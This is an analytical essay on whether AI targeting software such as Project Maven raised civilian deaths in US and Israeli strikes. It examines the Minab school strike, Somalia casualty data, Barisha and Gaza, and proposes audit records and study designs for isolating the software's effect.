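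Even a published inquiry may not settle whether an error came from the system or the people using it. Crootof treats the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of automation bias, in which the ship's combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon and the crew believed it. Kahn and colleagues use the same event as an example of the opposite error, in which the system was right and the crew overrode it. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the system. Counting the event as one AI error or one human error would leave out one of these accounts.

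### Would a slower process without AI have struck the school?

Planners working without AI would have started from the same wrong entry and could have chosen the same building. The people maintaining the entry had left its label in place for about ten years after the school got its own wall and entrances, and for seven years after an analyst noticed. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not made Iran's navy a top priority and paid more attention to the country's missiles.

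A slower process would have given staff more chances to notice the mistake. The playground was visible on free satellite images, so checking this one site might have taken a few minutes. Such a check is easy to skip when staff are preparing 1,000 targets for a single day. Maven helped make that pace possible, so blaming the pace does not rule out the software as a cause. But pace and software are separate choices, because a commander could use Maven and still require someone to look at a recent image of every target.

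Timing also affects whether a targeting error shows up in casualty records. With fewer strikes on the first day, US planners might have left this site for later. They would probably have reached it eventually, since by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But the missiles hit in the opening hour of the war, while children were in class. If the strike had come weeks later, the school might have been closed, and the same error would not have appeared in the casualty records.

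A process without AI but with the same data and deadline would probably also have hit the school. A process with time to check each target afresh would have had a good chance of sparing it, with or without Maven. Both judgements are uncertain because they depend on accounts from unnamed officials.

Even if we knew the exact error rates of targeting with and without AI, we would still be uncertain whether AI caused the error in a particular strike. Suppose that 100 sites in a database have become civilian since anyone last checked them. Staff using AI fail to notice the change at 80 of them, whereas with an older, slower process they would miss it at 60.

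- Of the 80 sites that staff miss with AI, the older process would also miss at most 60. It would therefore catch at least 20, or 25 percent.
- The older process catches only 40 sites altogether, so it would catch at most 40 of the 80, or 50 percent.

If we know only that a site was one of the 80, the chance that the older process would have spared it is between 25 and 50 percent. If both processes had missed 60 sites each, the range would widen to 0 to 67 percent, because they might have missed the same sites or different ones. Narrowing the range requires details about the particular site, such as whether its playground appeared in the images staff had in front of them.

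### What a strike record would need

An audit of the AI's part in a strike would need at least the fields below. The last column gives what is public about Minab.

| Field | Question it would help answer | Public information on Minab |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Did it propose the target, rank it or only display it? | Maven recommended the site, according to Bloomberg |
| Software version and settings | Could investigators run the same system again? | None |
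| Score and threshold | How strongly did the system favour this target, and how strong did the score have to be? | None |
| Date and origin of each source | Was the evidence current? | The military label was about ten years out of date |
| Alerts and responses | Did anyone see a warning and dismiss it? | Commanders ignored alerts, according to CNN |
| Review time and decision | Was there time for a real check, and did the reviewer change anything? | Work on target lists took minutes, not hours |
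| Casualty forecast | How many civilians did planners expect to harm? | None |
| Outcome and cause | Who died, and which step failed? | 157 dead, according to the UN mission |

A field can also be empty for a good reason. If a target came from a database entry and not from an image, there may have been no recognition score. An auditor needs to know whether a score never existed or was not saved. Review time can also be a misleading measure of scrutiny, because an analyst can leave a file open for an hour without reading it, or recognise a familiar site in seconds.

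The record has to preserve the data and software as they were when the officer approved the strike. If someone corrects the Minab entry afterwards and keeps only the new version, a later investigator will find the site correctly listed as a school, with no trace of the error. Similarly, after dozens of changes, today's Maven might flag the site, but that would be little evidence of how the version that recommended it in February worked.

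Armies would have a good reason to keep individual scores secret, because an enemy who learned the threshold could work out how to stay below it. This doesn't justify leaving the scores unrecorded. An inspector with a security clearance could check the full record, and the public could get a shorter one with details such as whether software proposed the target, how old the evidence was and which step failed.

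### Which rules ask for any of this

Existing American rules cover mainly the last two rows of the table. The damage-estimation method produces a forecast for some strikes, doctrine calls for an assessment afterwards, and Congress requires an annual report on civilian casualties. Cases like al-Rawi's show that these rules can lead to an official finding of harm without a record of the software's role.

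The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review when the department buys or modifies autonomous weapons. That review takes place in advance, so it cannot explain a particular death. Officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide, which makes it a decision-support system, not the kind of weapon the directive was written for.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a rule that comes closer to what an audit needs. Congress would use the annual defence spending law to make the Pentagon disclose "if, when, and which targeting algorithms are implicated in incidents of civilian harm", including systems that only support decisions. This would fill in the first row of the table and part of the second, but not the score, the age of the evidence or the review time. It would also force the military to start recording when it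 uses algorithms, because it could not make the disclosures without those records.

The same article proposes pass-or-fail tests of whether targeting algorithms avoid recommending strikes where protected emblems such as the red cross are present. These tests would be useful for aid convoys and hospitals but would not have saved the school in Minab unless it had displayed such an emblem.

Other proposals concern what happens after a disaster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. In March, Human Rights Watch called on the United States to publish the Minab findings and said militaries should not base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations. The second demand would be hard to enforce without a record of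 what the reviewer did, because a log containing only the approver's name does not show whether approval took 20 seconds or an hour.

Crootof favours a mechanism to compensate civilians harmed by wartime accidents, because the law offers them little if nobody acted wilfully. Such a mechanism could help families without settling whether a person or a machine made the mistake. It would also create a reason to investigate smaller cases that never reach the news.

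### Why disasters do not reveal how often errors happen

The Minab investigation has identified a specific kind of error, in which software passes on an outdated entry and people take the software's recommendation as a sign that the entry is sound. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen and to justify a remedy, such as requiring a recent image for every target.

A single strike does not show how often the error happens. If Minab were the only misidentification among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days, the rate would be about 0.008 percent. That is a minimum, because it assumes that every other target was correctly identified, and nobody outside the military has checked them. The actual rate could be a hundred times higher without contradicting any public information.

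Investigators focus on the strikes that kill the most people. Suppose an army strikes 100 wrong targets, of which 10 strikes kill more than 20 people each and 90 kill two or fewer each. If journalists learn of 9 of the 10 large errors and 9 of the 90 small ones, they would know of 18 errors and miss 82. Half of the errors they know of would be large, although only a tenth of the army's errors were.

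Some kinds of error are also easier to prove than others. Outsiders can use the remaining walls, satellite images and class registers to show that a building was a school. If software links the wrong man to a phone, the evidence is in intercepts that only the army holds. A collection of proven errors will therefore overrepresent misidentified buildings relative to misidentified people. An engineer relying on it to decide what to fix might improve the checks on building records and never look at the phone data.

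Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Like the similar figure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff footnote, this figure is a share of known harm, not of strikes.

Attention to AI creates a further bias. Investigators now ask whether AI contributed to a mistaken strike, which few people asked ten years ago. Known AI-related errors will therefore increase even if the software does not get worse. Some similar errors from earlier years will remain recorded as human mistakes because nobody asked about the software. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser who has long urged the military to check its forecasts, told O'Connor that without assessing the effects of operations that use AI, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse". Such an assessment would have to include the thousands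 of strikes that nobody has complained about.

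## More strikes or more harm per strike: separating volume from rate

With a count of every strike, including those nobody complained about, one can compare whole periods of a war instead of single disasters. A higher death toll can have two causes. Either the army carried out more strikes, or each strike killed more civilians on average:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

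AI can change the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike in opposite directions. An army that carries out 1,000 strikes, each killing an average of 0.4 civilians, kills 400 civilians. If software halves the rate to 0.2 but also lets the army carry out 3,000 strikes, the toll rises to 600. The army could then truthfully claim that its strikes had become twice as safe, even though they killed 50% more civilians in total.

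If the number of strikes is multiplied by V, deaths per strike must fall by a fraction 1 − 1/V for the total death toll to stay the same. Doubling the strikes requires a 50 percent fall, and multiplying them by five requires an 80 percent fall.

### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), also published by The Intercept, is one of the few attempts to compare civilian harm before and after an AI system arrived. It uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia for the two years on each side of December 2017, when Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase with US special forces. The first three rows below use totals from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The number of harmful strikes comes from the study's rounded shares, "1 in 7" and "more than 1 in 5".

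| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 9 (14%) | About 31 (20%) | 1.4 (for the share) |
| Deaths per harmful strike | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

At the old rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths come from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from the higher rate. This split is calculated here from the published totals and is not a finding of the study.

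The figure of 19 depends on the order of the calculation. If the number of strikes had stayed at 64, the higher rate would have added only 8 deaths. The other 11 occurred because the number of strikes and the rate both rose, so one could assign them to either factor. Volume accounts for 35 to 46 of the extra deaths, which is most of them however the 11 are assigned.

The last two rows show that the rate rose because strikes harmed civilians more often, even though the harmful ones killed slightly fewer people each. That would fit a larger number of small mistakes better than a few very deadly ones, although the evidence for any change in the rate is weak.

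The rise from 14 to 20 percent in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The difference is about 1.1 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. If "more than 1 in 5" means 33 strikes instead of 31, the difference is still only 1.3 standard errors.

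Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one bad strike can kill many people. Two strikes with ten deaths each would produce the whole increase. Without them, the later period would have 59 deaths in 151 strikes, or 0.39 per strike, the same as before. But the rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance.

The Intercept's headline, that civilian deaths rose when the US military implemented AI, accurately describes the totals. Concluding that AI caused the rise also requires assuming that Airwars recorded both periods equally well, that the later strikes used AI, and that nothing else changed. Shabibi does not draw that conclusion. The study names other factors that contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

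### Whether the records are equally good for both periods

The number of strikes also rose in official figures. Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Africa Daily Voice's *Somalia theater sees 28 US air raids against al-Shabaab militants in 2019* (2019). The Intercept gives 14 for 2016 and 63 for 2019. The total therefore rose from 49 strikes in 2016–2017 to 110 in 2018–2019, a ratio of 2.2, close to the 2.4 in Airwars' data. Airwars' totals are higher mainly because they include strikes that the United States has not acknowledged.

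The records of deaths are less comparable. Airwars notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The recorder therefore changed in the middle of the study's second period.

The Bureau's own list for 2018, which survives in Airwars' *Somalia* archive, has 2 to 11 civilians killed in air and drone strikes and up to 5 in other US attacks. Even at the maximum of 16 deaths, about 63 of the study's 79 deaths would have to come from 2019 and the last weeks of 2017. More likely, Airwars later found deaths from 2018 that the Bureau had not counted. If its researchers looked harder at recent strikes than at those from 2016 and 2017, part of the rise would come from better recording.

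The study also seems to use a looser standard of evidence than Airwars uses for its headline figure. Its two periods add up to 104 deaths, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for Somalia in all years since 2007, so it must include incidents that Airwars grades as weak or contested.

Contested incidents are a problem in Somalia, where several forces carry out air strikes. A UN analysis, described in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, covered 74 air strikes there between January 2016 and October 2017. Those strikes caused 57 civilian casualties, and the UN blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of them. Only 14 of the 74 strikes had US support.

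Wrong attribution could push the comparison either way:

- If 10 of the 25 earlier deaths came from 5 Kenyan strikes, the true old rate would be 15 ÷ 59, or 0.25, and the rate would have doubled after Maven.
- If 20 of the 79 later deaths came from 10 strikes by other forces, the true new rate would be 59 ÷ 143, or 0.41, and the rate would barely have changed.

A later case shows how much attribution can matter. In Airwars' data, US strikes in Somalia more than doubled from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) found that almost all of the increase came from alleged strikes, which rose from 7 to 32, while strikes the US had declared rose from 13 to 15. In 13 of the alleged cases, Airwars recorded that no source directly implicated the United States, and Turkish drones may have carried out some of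 the attacks.

New America concluded that Airwars' broad criteria make its data less useful for comparing periods of the same war. Emily Tripp, Airwars' director, replied that the criteria exist to catch strikes that might otherwise go unreported, and that governments are responsible for declaring their own strikes. Both points are reasonable. Airwars designed its list to prompt questions to Africa Command, so the list will include some strikes that were not American. In August 2024, Airwars added a category for unidentified international forces.

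### Whether the later strikes used AI

Maven was present in Somalia throughout the second period. Breaking Defense (2018) reported an official's confirmation that Africa Command had been using it since December and that the team had updated the algorithm about six times in five days early on. But Maven's presence at a base does not prove that it contributed to a strike, and special operators at first disconnected it.

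The early software was also limited. It marked objects in video from small ScanEagle drones, and the team planned to extend it to the larger Predator and Reaper drones by the summer of 2018, according to a news report reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). The general in charge called the first deployment "prototype warfare". Kraus recounts that the Army began testing how the Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting only in 2020, which was after the study's second period had ended.

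The fewer strikes that used Maven, the larger its effect on each of them must have been to explain the change. If it played a part in 38 of the later strikes, a quarter of them, and the other 115 killed civilians at the old rate, those 115 would account for about 45 deaths. The remaining 34 deaths would have come from the 38 strikes with Maven, at 0.9 deaths per strike, more than twice the old rate. This is possible, since Manson's book reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10 percent. But those figures are not specific to Somalia, and people still decided which detections to act on.

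### What else changed in 2017

In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated southern Somalia an area of active hostilities for 180 days. Good Morning America reported at the time that forces in such areas needed only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not hurt civilians, rather than the "near certainty" required elsewhere. The designation also lifted the requirement of near certainty that a lawful target was present, according to Just Security, and that change is directly relevant to misidentification.

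It is unclear how much the standard changed in practice. According to Airwars, General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, said he would keep the near-certainty rule on civilian harm, although he could now order strikes without asking the White House. New rules later in 2017 reportedly kept that requirement too. Human Rights Watch (2017) noted that its field research under the previous administration had found that US forces did not always follow the rule. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations in Africa until 2017, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting had changed dramatically that year.

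The change in who could approve a strike is better established than the change in the standard for civilians, and it probably had more effect on the number of strikes. A general who doesn't need clearance from Washington can approve more strikes, and faster. Shabibi also cites this change, along with greater use of private contractors.

The timing also suggests that Maven was not the main cause of the higher volume. The official count rose by a factor of 2.5 from 2016 to 2017, before the software arrived, and by a factor of 1.3 in each of the next two years. The think tank New America's independent count of US strikes and raids shows the same pattern, with 13 in 2016, 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019). Maven cannot have started the increase, but it may have helped sustain it, because its purpose was to find more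 targets sooner.

The looser rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so the study's "before" period includes part of their effect. If the rules raised the rate of harm, the baseline of 0.39 is too high and the study understates how much they raised it.

The April 2018 strike near El Buur shows how hard it is to separate the causes. It was the first strike in which Africa Command admitted killing civilians in Somalia. It killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a ride with some men. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Civilian Harm* (2023), the Americans had mistaken the woman and child for a man. Maven had been in the country for four months, but the Americans could have misread the drone video without it, under rules that required less certainty.

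None of this shows that Maven was harmless, and the same confounders could hide a benefit. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike to 0.65, Maven could have cut them by a fifth to reach the observed 0.52. The data support Shabibi's more cautious claim that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, but they also contain little evidence that AI raised harm per strike.

### The van at Barisha

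A public account describes Maven's role in at least one strike from this period. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, was hiding. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle on a nearby road that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book.

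Helicopters fired on a van carrying three men. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, and an aid group later produced receipts showing that he had been transporting olives in the days before the attack.

The Pentagon concluded in a confidential review, completed in June 2020, that the men had been a threat because they did not heed warning shots. NPR obtained a redacted copy by suing and reported on it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi* (2023). According to aerial photographs in the review, the shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. At 15 miles an hour on an unlit road, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

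The other evidence that the men were fighters was thin. A pilot reported a secondary explosion, which would suggest weapons in the van, but reviewers could not determine what it was. An official withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van. The Pentagon did not contact Barakat, and Central Command deemed the allegations not credible. An Airwars staff member objected in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that the 14-page review had found no civilian harm despite Barakat's detailed testimony. The Pentagon has never released the results of a second review.

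Larry Lewis told NPR that the strike looked like misidentification. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then judged it hostile. If they were wrong, the detection would still count as a success in a measure of Maven's precision.

The software may still have been a cause of the deaths. If nobody had noticed the van, it might have driven on, or the American troops it was heading towards, about 340 metres away, might have fired on it anyway. If it would have driven on, Maven led to a strike that would not otherwise have happened. Extra strikes of this kind increase the volume factor, even if the software's detections are perfect. Because the official record lists no civilian casualties, including this strike would lower the measured rate of harm.

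### Gaza in October 2023

In Israel's campaign in Gaza, unlike the one in Somalia, the number of strikes and the harm per strike both rose sharply at once. Airwars recorded at least 5,139 civilians killed in 606 incidents over 25 days in October 2023, an average of 8.5 per incident. That toll was almost four times the toll in March 2017, during the battle for Mosul, which had been the deadliest month for civilians in Airwars' records, according to The New Arab's *First month of Gaza war 'most destructive' for civilians this century*. Airwars also reported that at least 65 incidents each killed 20 or more civilians. These were 11 percent of the incidents but accounted for at least a quarter of the deaths.

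According to Airwars, more than nine in ten of the women and children killed were in residential buildings, and when civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members died. This fits accounts of strikes on suspected militants in their houses.

These averages measure deaths per harmful incident, not per strike. Airwars does not record attacks that killed only militants, as ScheerPost (2024) explains, and attacks on empty buildings leave no casualties to record. The number of strikes has to come from the army, which counted 15,000 targets by 10 November. At an even pace, that would be about 10,700 targets in 25 days and 0.48 civilian deaths per target, close to the 0.52 deaths per strike in Somalia. This similarity means very little because a "target" in Gaza could be an empty flat or a tunnel shaft, and the Gaza figure would rise to about 0.64 if another 200 incidents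 that Airwars was still assessing were as deadly as the rest.

An average over harmful strikes alone can even rise when an army becomes more careful. Take two invented sets of 100 strikes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that kill 1 civilian | 20 | 0 |
| Strikes that kill 10 civilians | 5 | 5 |
| Civilian deaths | 70 | 50 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per harmful strike | 2.8 | 10 |

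Removing the small accidents cuts the toll by almost a third but more than triples the average for harmful strikes. *Numbers of civilian deaths per airstrike in 2023 Gaza far higher* found 10.1 deaths per casualty-causing strike in Gaza in October 2023, compared with a global average of 7.4, and the same caution applies to that finding. Israel's earlier campaigns in Gaza had much lower averages, but the averages in Mosul and Aleppo were about twice the October 2023 figure. The heaviest bombing of those two cities came before Maven's first deployment, so an army can reach such averages without AI.

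The army's decision to allow more harm per strike is also a well-documented explanation for a higher rate in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership issued an order letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The limit had previously been five, or on rare occasions ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. The army's earlier practice was also to attack the targets of such strikes when they were alone outside. Airwars notes that its data for the investigation included 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

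Country News reported that the army acknowledged its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently followed the law. According to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*, the New York Times also found that the army had used contested methods to estimate the risk to civilians and had struck with less intelligence than in earlier wars. These changes came in the same weeks that the army expanded its use of Lavender and Gospel, so comparing deaths before and after October 2023 cannot isolate the effect of the software.

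It may not even make sense to divide the deaths in Gaza between software and rules, because each made the other more deadly. In an invented campaign that grows from 1,000 strikes at one civilian death each to 5,000 strikes at four, the toll rises from 1,000 to 20,000:

| Cause of the extra deaths | Calculation | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| More strikes at the old rate | 4,000 × 1 | 4,000 |
| Higher rate at the old volume | 1,000 × 3 | 3,000 |
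| Both changes together | 4,000 × 3 | 12,000 |

If software supplied the extra targets and a new limit on bystander deaths raised the number killed per strike, most of the extra deaths would not have happened without both. An army that will not bomb junior militants at home with their families has little use for a list of thousands of them, and permission to kill 20 bystanders per strike leads to far fewer deaths if the army has only a few hundred names. People who blame the algorithm and people who blame the commanders can therefore both cite the 12,000 deaths as evidence.

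### Tempo and volume in Iran

The volume of strikes in Iran is public only as round totals. *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* describes the opening day's 1,000 targets as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq and credits AI systems with the acceleration. Over the 38 days for which the Pentagon has given a total, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. The coalition against the Islamic State averaged about 24 strikes a day in its first three years, or about 49 counting every separate engagement, so the tempo in Iran was roughly 7 to 14 times higher.

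AI alone would not explain a sevenfold increase in strikes, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and on what the president wants to achieve. Targets differ too, since the Islamic State was an armed group spread across towns, while Iran is a country with bases, factories and a navy to attack. If AI had caused the whole increase, deaths per strike would have to fall by 86 percent for the death toll to stay the same.

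Tempo is also different from total volume. If US planners would have struck the same sites eventually, as reports of a mostly exhausted target list suggest, faster software brought the strikes forward without adding any. AI could then affect the toll only through the rate. Speed might raise the rate by leaving less time to check each site, or lower the total if it shortened the war. But if a quick supply of targets encouraged commanders to attack sites they would otherwise have left alone, the software accounts for part of the volume.

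Across 13,000 targets, even a very low error rate leads to repeated disasters. One misidentified site in every 1,000 would mean 13 in total. The 157 deaths at the school in Minab alone add 0.012 civilian deaths per target to the average for the whole campaign. A campaign with a tenth of the targets and the same error rate might well have had no strike like the one in Minab.

### The case that AI makes strikes more discriminating

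Supporters of military AI argue that it lowers the harm per strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* presents the argument that software could vet targets faster and more accurately, giving commanders more confidence that they can limit collateral damage. Palantir demonstrated the idea at an AI expo in Washington with software that combines data from several sources.

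Studies of past mistakes make this plausible. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find what had led to civilian harm. In one, a pilot mistook the location of a threat and attacked the wrong place, causing casualties among both civilians and friendly forces. Software that compared the threat's reported position with the aim point might have caught the error. The review identifies problems that AI could help with, but it does not measure how often AI has prevented them.

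Better detection could also save lives. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes a test in which a person took 40 seconds to notice a man in a video feed and Maven took less than one. If the man had been a bystander walking towards a target, the extra 39 seconds could have been enough to call off the strike. A 2021 drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part, killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would be alive if the effort to put AI on drone feeds had not been delayed.

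That claim assumes that the analysts in Kabul failed to see something. They had watched the car and wrongly concluded that its driver was a threat. A detector that draws boxes around cars and people might have spotted the children near the car in time, but it would not necessarily have changed the analysts' minds about the driver. In Barisha, by contrast, Maven improved what the troops could see, and the result was a strike on men who were probably civilians.

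The equation leaves out deaths caused by enemies who survive. Retired general David Deptula asked how many people had died because US forces let Mullah Omar go in 2001. This is an argument for more strikes, but it does not show that AI makes each one safer.

Palantir's reply to the Somalia study combines the two arguments. Bot Mutiny reports that a spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen, but gave no figures. One Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say such technology will save lives but never say how. Kraus thinks this complaint is easy to dispute, since AI can spot civilians whom people miss, but agrees that the net effect of automating warfare on civilian deaths is unclear.

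The net effect probably depends on what commanders do with the time the software saves. Staff could use an hour saved on imagery to check the same target again or to move on to the next one. In Iran, much of the saved time seems to have gone into more targets.

Somalia would be a good place to test Palantir's claim today, because Africa Command still announces its strikes. There had been at least 104 by the end of November, a record, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). That many strikes would kill 41 civilians at the rate from before Maven's arrival, or 54 at the rate from after it. The real number could be far from both, and the command no longer publishes casualty estimates to check these figures against.

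## Study designs that could isolate the effect of AI

Maven reached Somalia within a year of the looser strike rules, so comparing casualty totals from before and after its arrival cannot separate its effect from that of the rules. To isolate the effect of the software, a study needs to compare strikes that used it with otherwise similar strikes that did not. Researchers can look for such a comparison in several ways, but most require records that only the attacking military holds.

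### Comparing similar strikes with and without AI

In the most direct design, analysts sort strikes into groups with the same type of target, place, time of day, weapon and rules of engagement. Within each group, they compare the share of AI-assisted strikes that killed or injured civilians with the share of unassisted strikes that did. The comparison is fair only if no factor missing from the records affected both the decision to use AI and the risk to civilians. For example, if staff use the software mainly when they are short of time, haste could cause mistakes that analysts would attribute to the software.

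A military could run this study on any campaign in which it used AI for some strikes and recorded which ones. Central Command could not say whether AI had played a part in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which suggests it had no such record in 2024.

Larry Lewis made this kind of comparison for an earlier technology, the armed drone. Working for a division of the Joint Staff, he used classified data to compare drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The military released only a summary, which is quoted in Geographical Imaginations (2013), a blog on war and geography. Drones were about ten times as likely as crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties in an engagement, but the number of casualties per incident was about the same.

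The two denominators confused many readers. In Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis explains that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that caused civilian casualties. Suppose crewed aircraft harm civilians in 10 of 1,000 engagements and drones in 10 of 100, with three casualties each time. The drones' rate is ten times higher, but each type of aircraft causes 30 casualties. The Guardian was therefore wrong to report that drones had caused ten times more casualties. Drones released about 5 to 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan. If their share of engagements was similar and their incident rate was ten times higher, they caused roughly 34 to 39 percent of the incidents.

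Lewis attributed the difference partly to drone crews and analysts having little training in how to avoid harming civilians. CNA, the research organisation where Lewis later published, also points to planning. So the study measured the effect of drones as the military used them at the time. A study of AI in real operations would similarly measure the software together with the training and habits of its users. The combined effect is what matters to civilians, but it doesn't show whether to fix the software or the training.

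Commenters on the academic blog Duck of Minerva questioned whether the missions were comparable. Troops under fire may call in a crewed aircraft, while a drone may attack people whose behaviour looks suspicious, and these situations carry different risks whichever aircraft is used. The categories also overlap. In February 2010, a few months before Lewis's period, a Predator drone tracked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, and two helicopters then attacked them, killing 15 to 21 civilians. A comparison by aircraft type would count this as a crewed strike, although a drone had tracked the convoy. AI makes this problem worse because software can contribute to a strike at many more points.

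Comparisons from public data are much weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, estimated that drone strikes were about thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft. CFR also calculated from official figures that there were 0.19 civilian deaths per drone strike in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, against 0.009 per air strike in Iraq and Syria, a ratio of about 21. But this compares different wars as well as different aircraft, and the setting matters. CNA found that drone strikes in Pakistan were more likely to cause civilian casualties than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. The ratio would also fall to about 4 if the official count for Iraq and Syria was a fifth of the true number and the other count was correct.

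### Adding a comparison theatre

A before-and-after study is more convincing if it also follows a theatre that did not get AI. Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians rises from 14 to 20 percent in a theatre that adopts AI, and from 14 to 18 percent in one that does not. The estimated effect of AI is then (20 − 14) − (18 − 14) = 2 percentage points. The other 4 points come from something that affected both theatres, such as new rules from Washington.

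This design needs the date when AI arrived and several years of strike and casualty counts for both theatres. It assumes that, without AI, the harm rate would have changed by the same amount in both. Recent history gives reason to doubt that assumption. The White House tightened its guidance for counterterrorism strikes in 2013, but CNA found that in 2013 and 2014 civilian casualty rates fell in Pakistan and rose in Yemen. CNA relied on open sources and recommended repeating the exercise with operational data.

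Outsiders could try this design now, because they would not need to know which strikes used AI. But they would have to choose the theatres carefully. Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month, so none of these wars can serve as a comparison for the others.

The result would also be diluted if, as may have happened in Somalia, staff used AI for only some of the strikes.

### Staggered introduction across commands

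If commands adopt the software at different times, those still without it can serve as the comparison group for those that have it. Analysts first compare the earliest adopter with all the others, then the second adopter with those still waiting, and so on. If harm changes in each command after it adopts the software, the pattern is hard to explain by any other single event.

A study that compares commands that adopted AI software at different times needs the date when each command began to use it for targeting, which may be much later than the date when its staff got accounts. The study also assumes that the order of adoption had nothing to do with expected changes in harm, which is doubtful because commands at war probably get new tools first. The US military has only a few regional commands, each with a single adoption date, so data on thousands of strikes in one command cannot make up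 for the small number of commands.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. If so, some strikes would not have happened without the software. This design includes the deaths those strikes caused because it compares total civilian deaths per command per month, whereas a comparison of similar strikes would miss them.

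The US military has largely lost the chance to compare units using Maven with units still waiting for it, at least for the system as a whole. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), so few units are likely to be without it.

The Pentagon could still stagger the release of new versions of Maven. After the strike in Minab, Maven gained the ability to reassess the intelligence behind a target. If commands had received this feature in random order, comparing those with it to those without it would have shown how many bad targets it caught. A VoxEU summary of a study of bombing in Vietnam notes that assigning drone strikes at random would be unethical. Randomising the order in which units receive an upgrade is easier to defend, at least if they can't all have it at once.

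### Random sampling of strike sites

Investigating a random sample of strikes would help the military find missed deaths and could also help researchers study the effect of AI. An auditor would draw strikes made with and without AI from the full log and give field investigators only the dates and coordinates. The investigators would not know which strikes had used AI, so their expectations about it could not affect the results.

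The design assumes that the log is complete and that sites the teams cannot reach resemble those they can. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal's visits to sites in northern Iraq showed that such fieldwork is feasible soon after a battle. A similar study in Iran would require the permission of a government with a strong interest in the outcome. It would endanger investigators and witnesses in areas of Somalia that al-Shabaab controls.

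Random sampling alone measures only how often strikes harm civilians. To estimate the effect of AI, the auditor must also match the sampled strikes or compare theatres.

### What a rounded computer score showed about bombing in Vietnam

Researchers can sometimes find a nearly random comparison in an army's own rules. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began rating the security of hamlets in the Hamlet Evaluation System. American advisers first graded the hamlets by judgement. From 1969 they answered 169 questions about each one, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners used the grade as one factor in deciding where to bomb.

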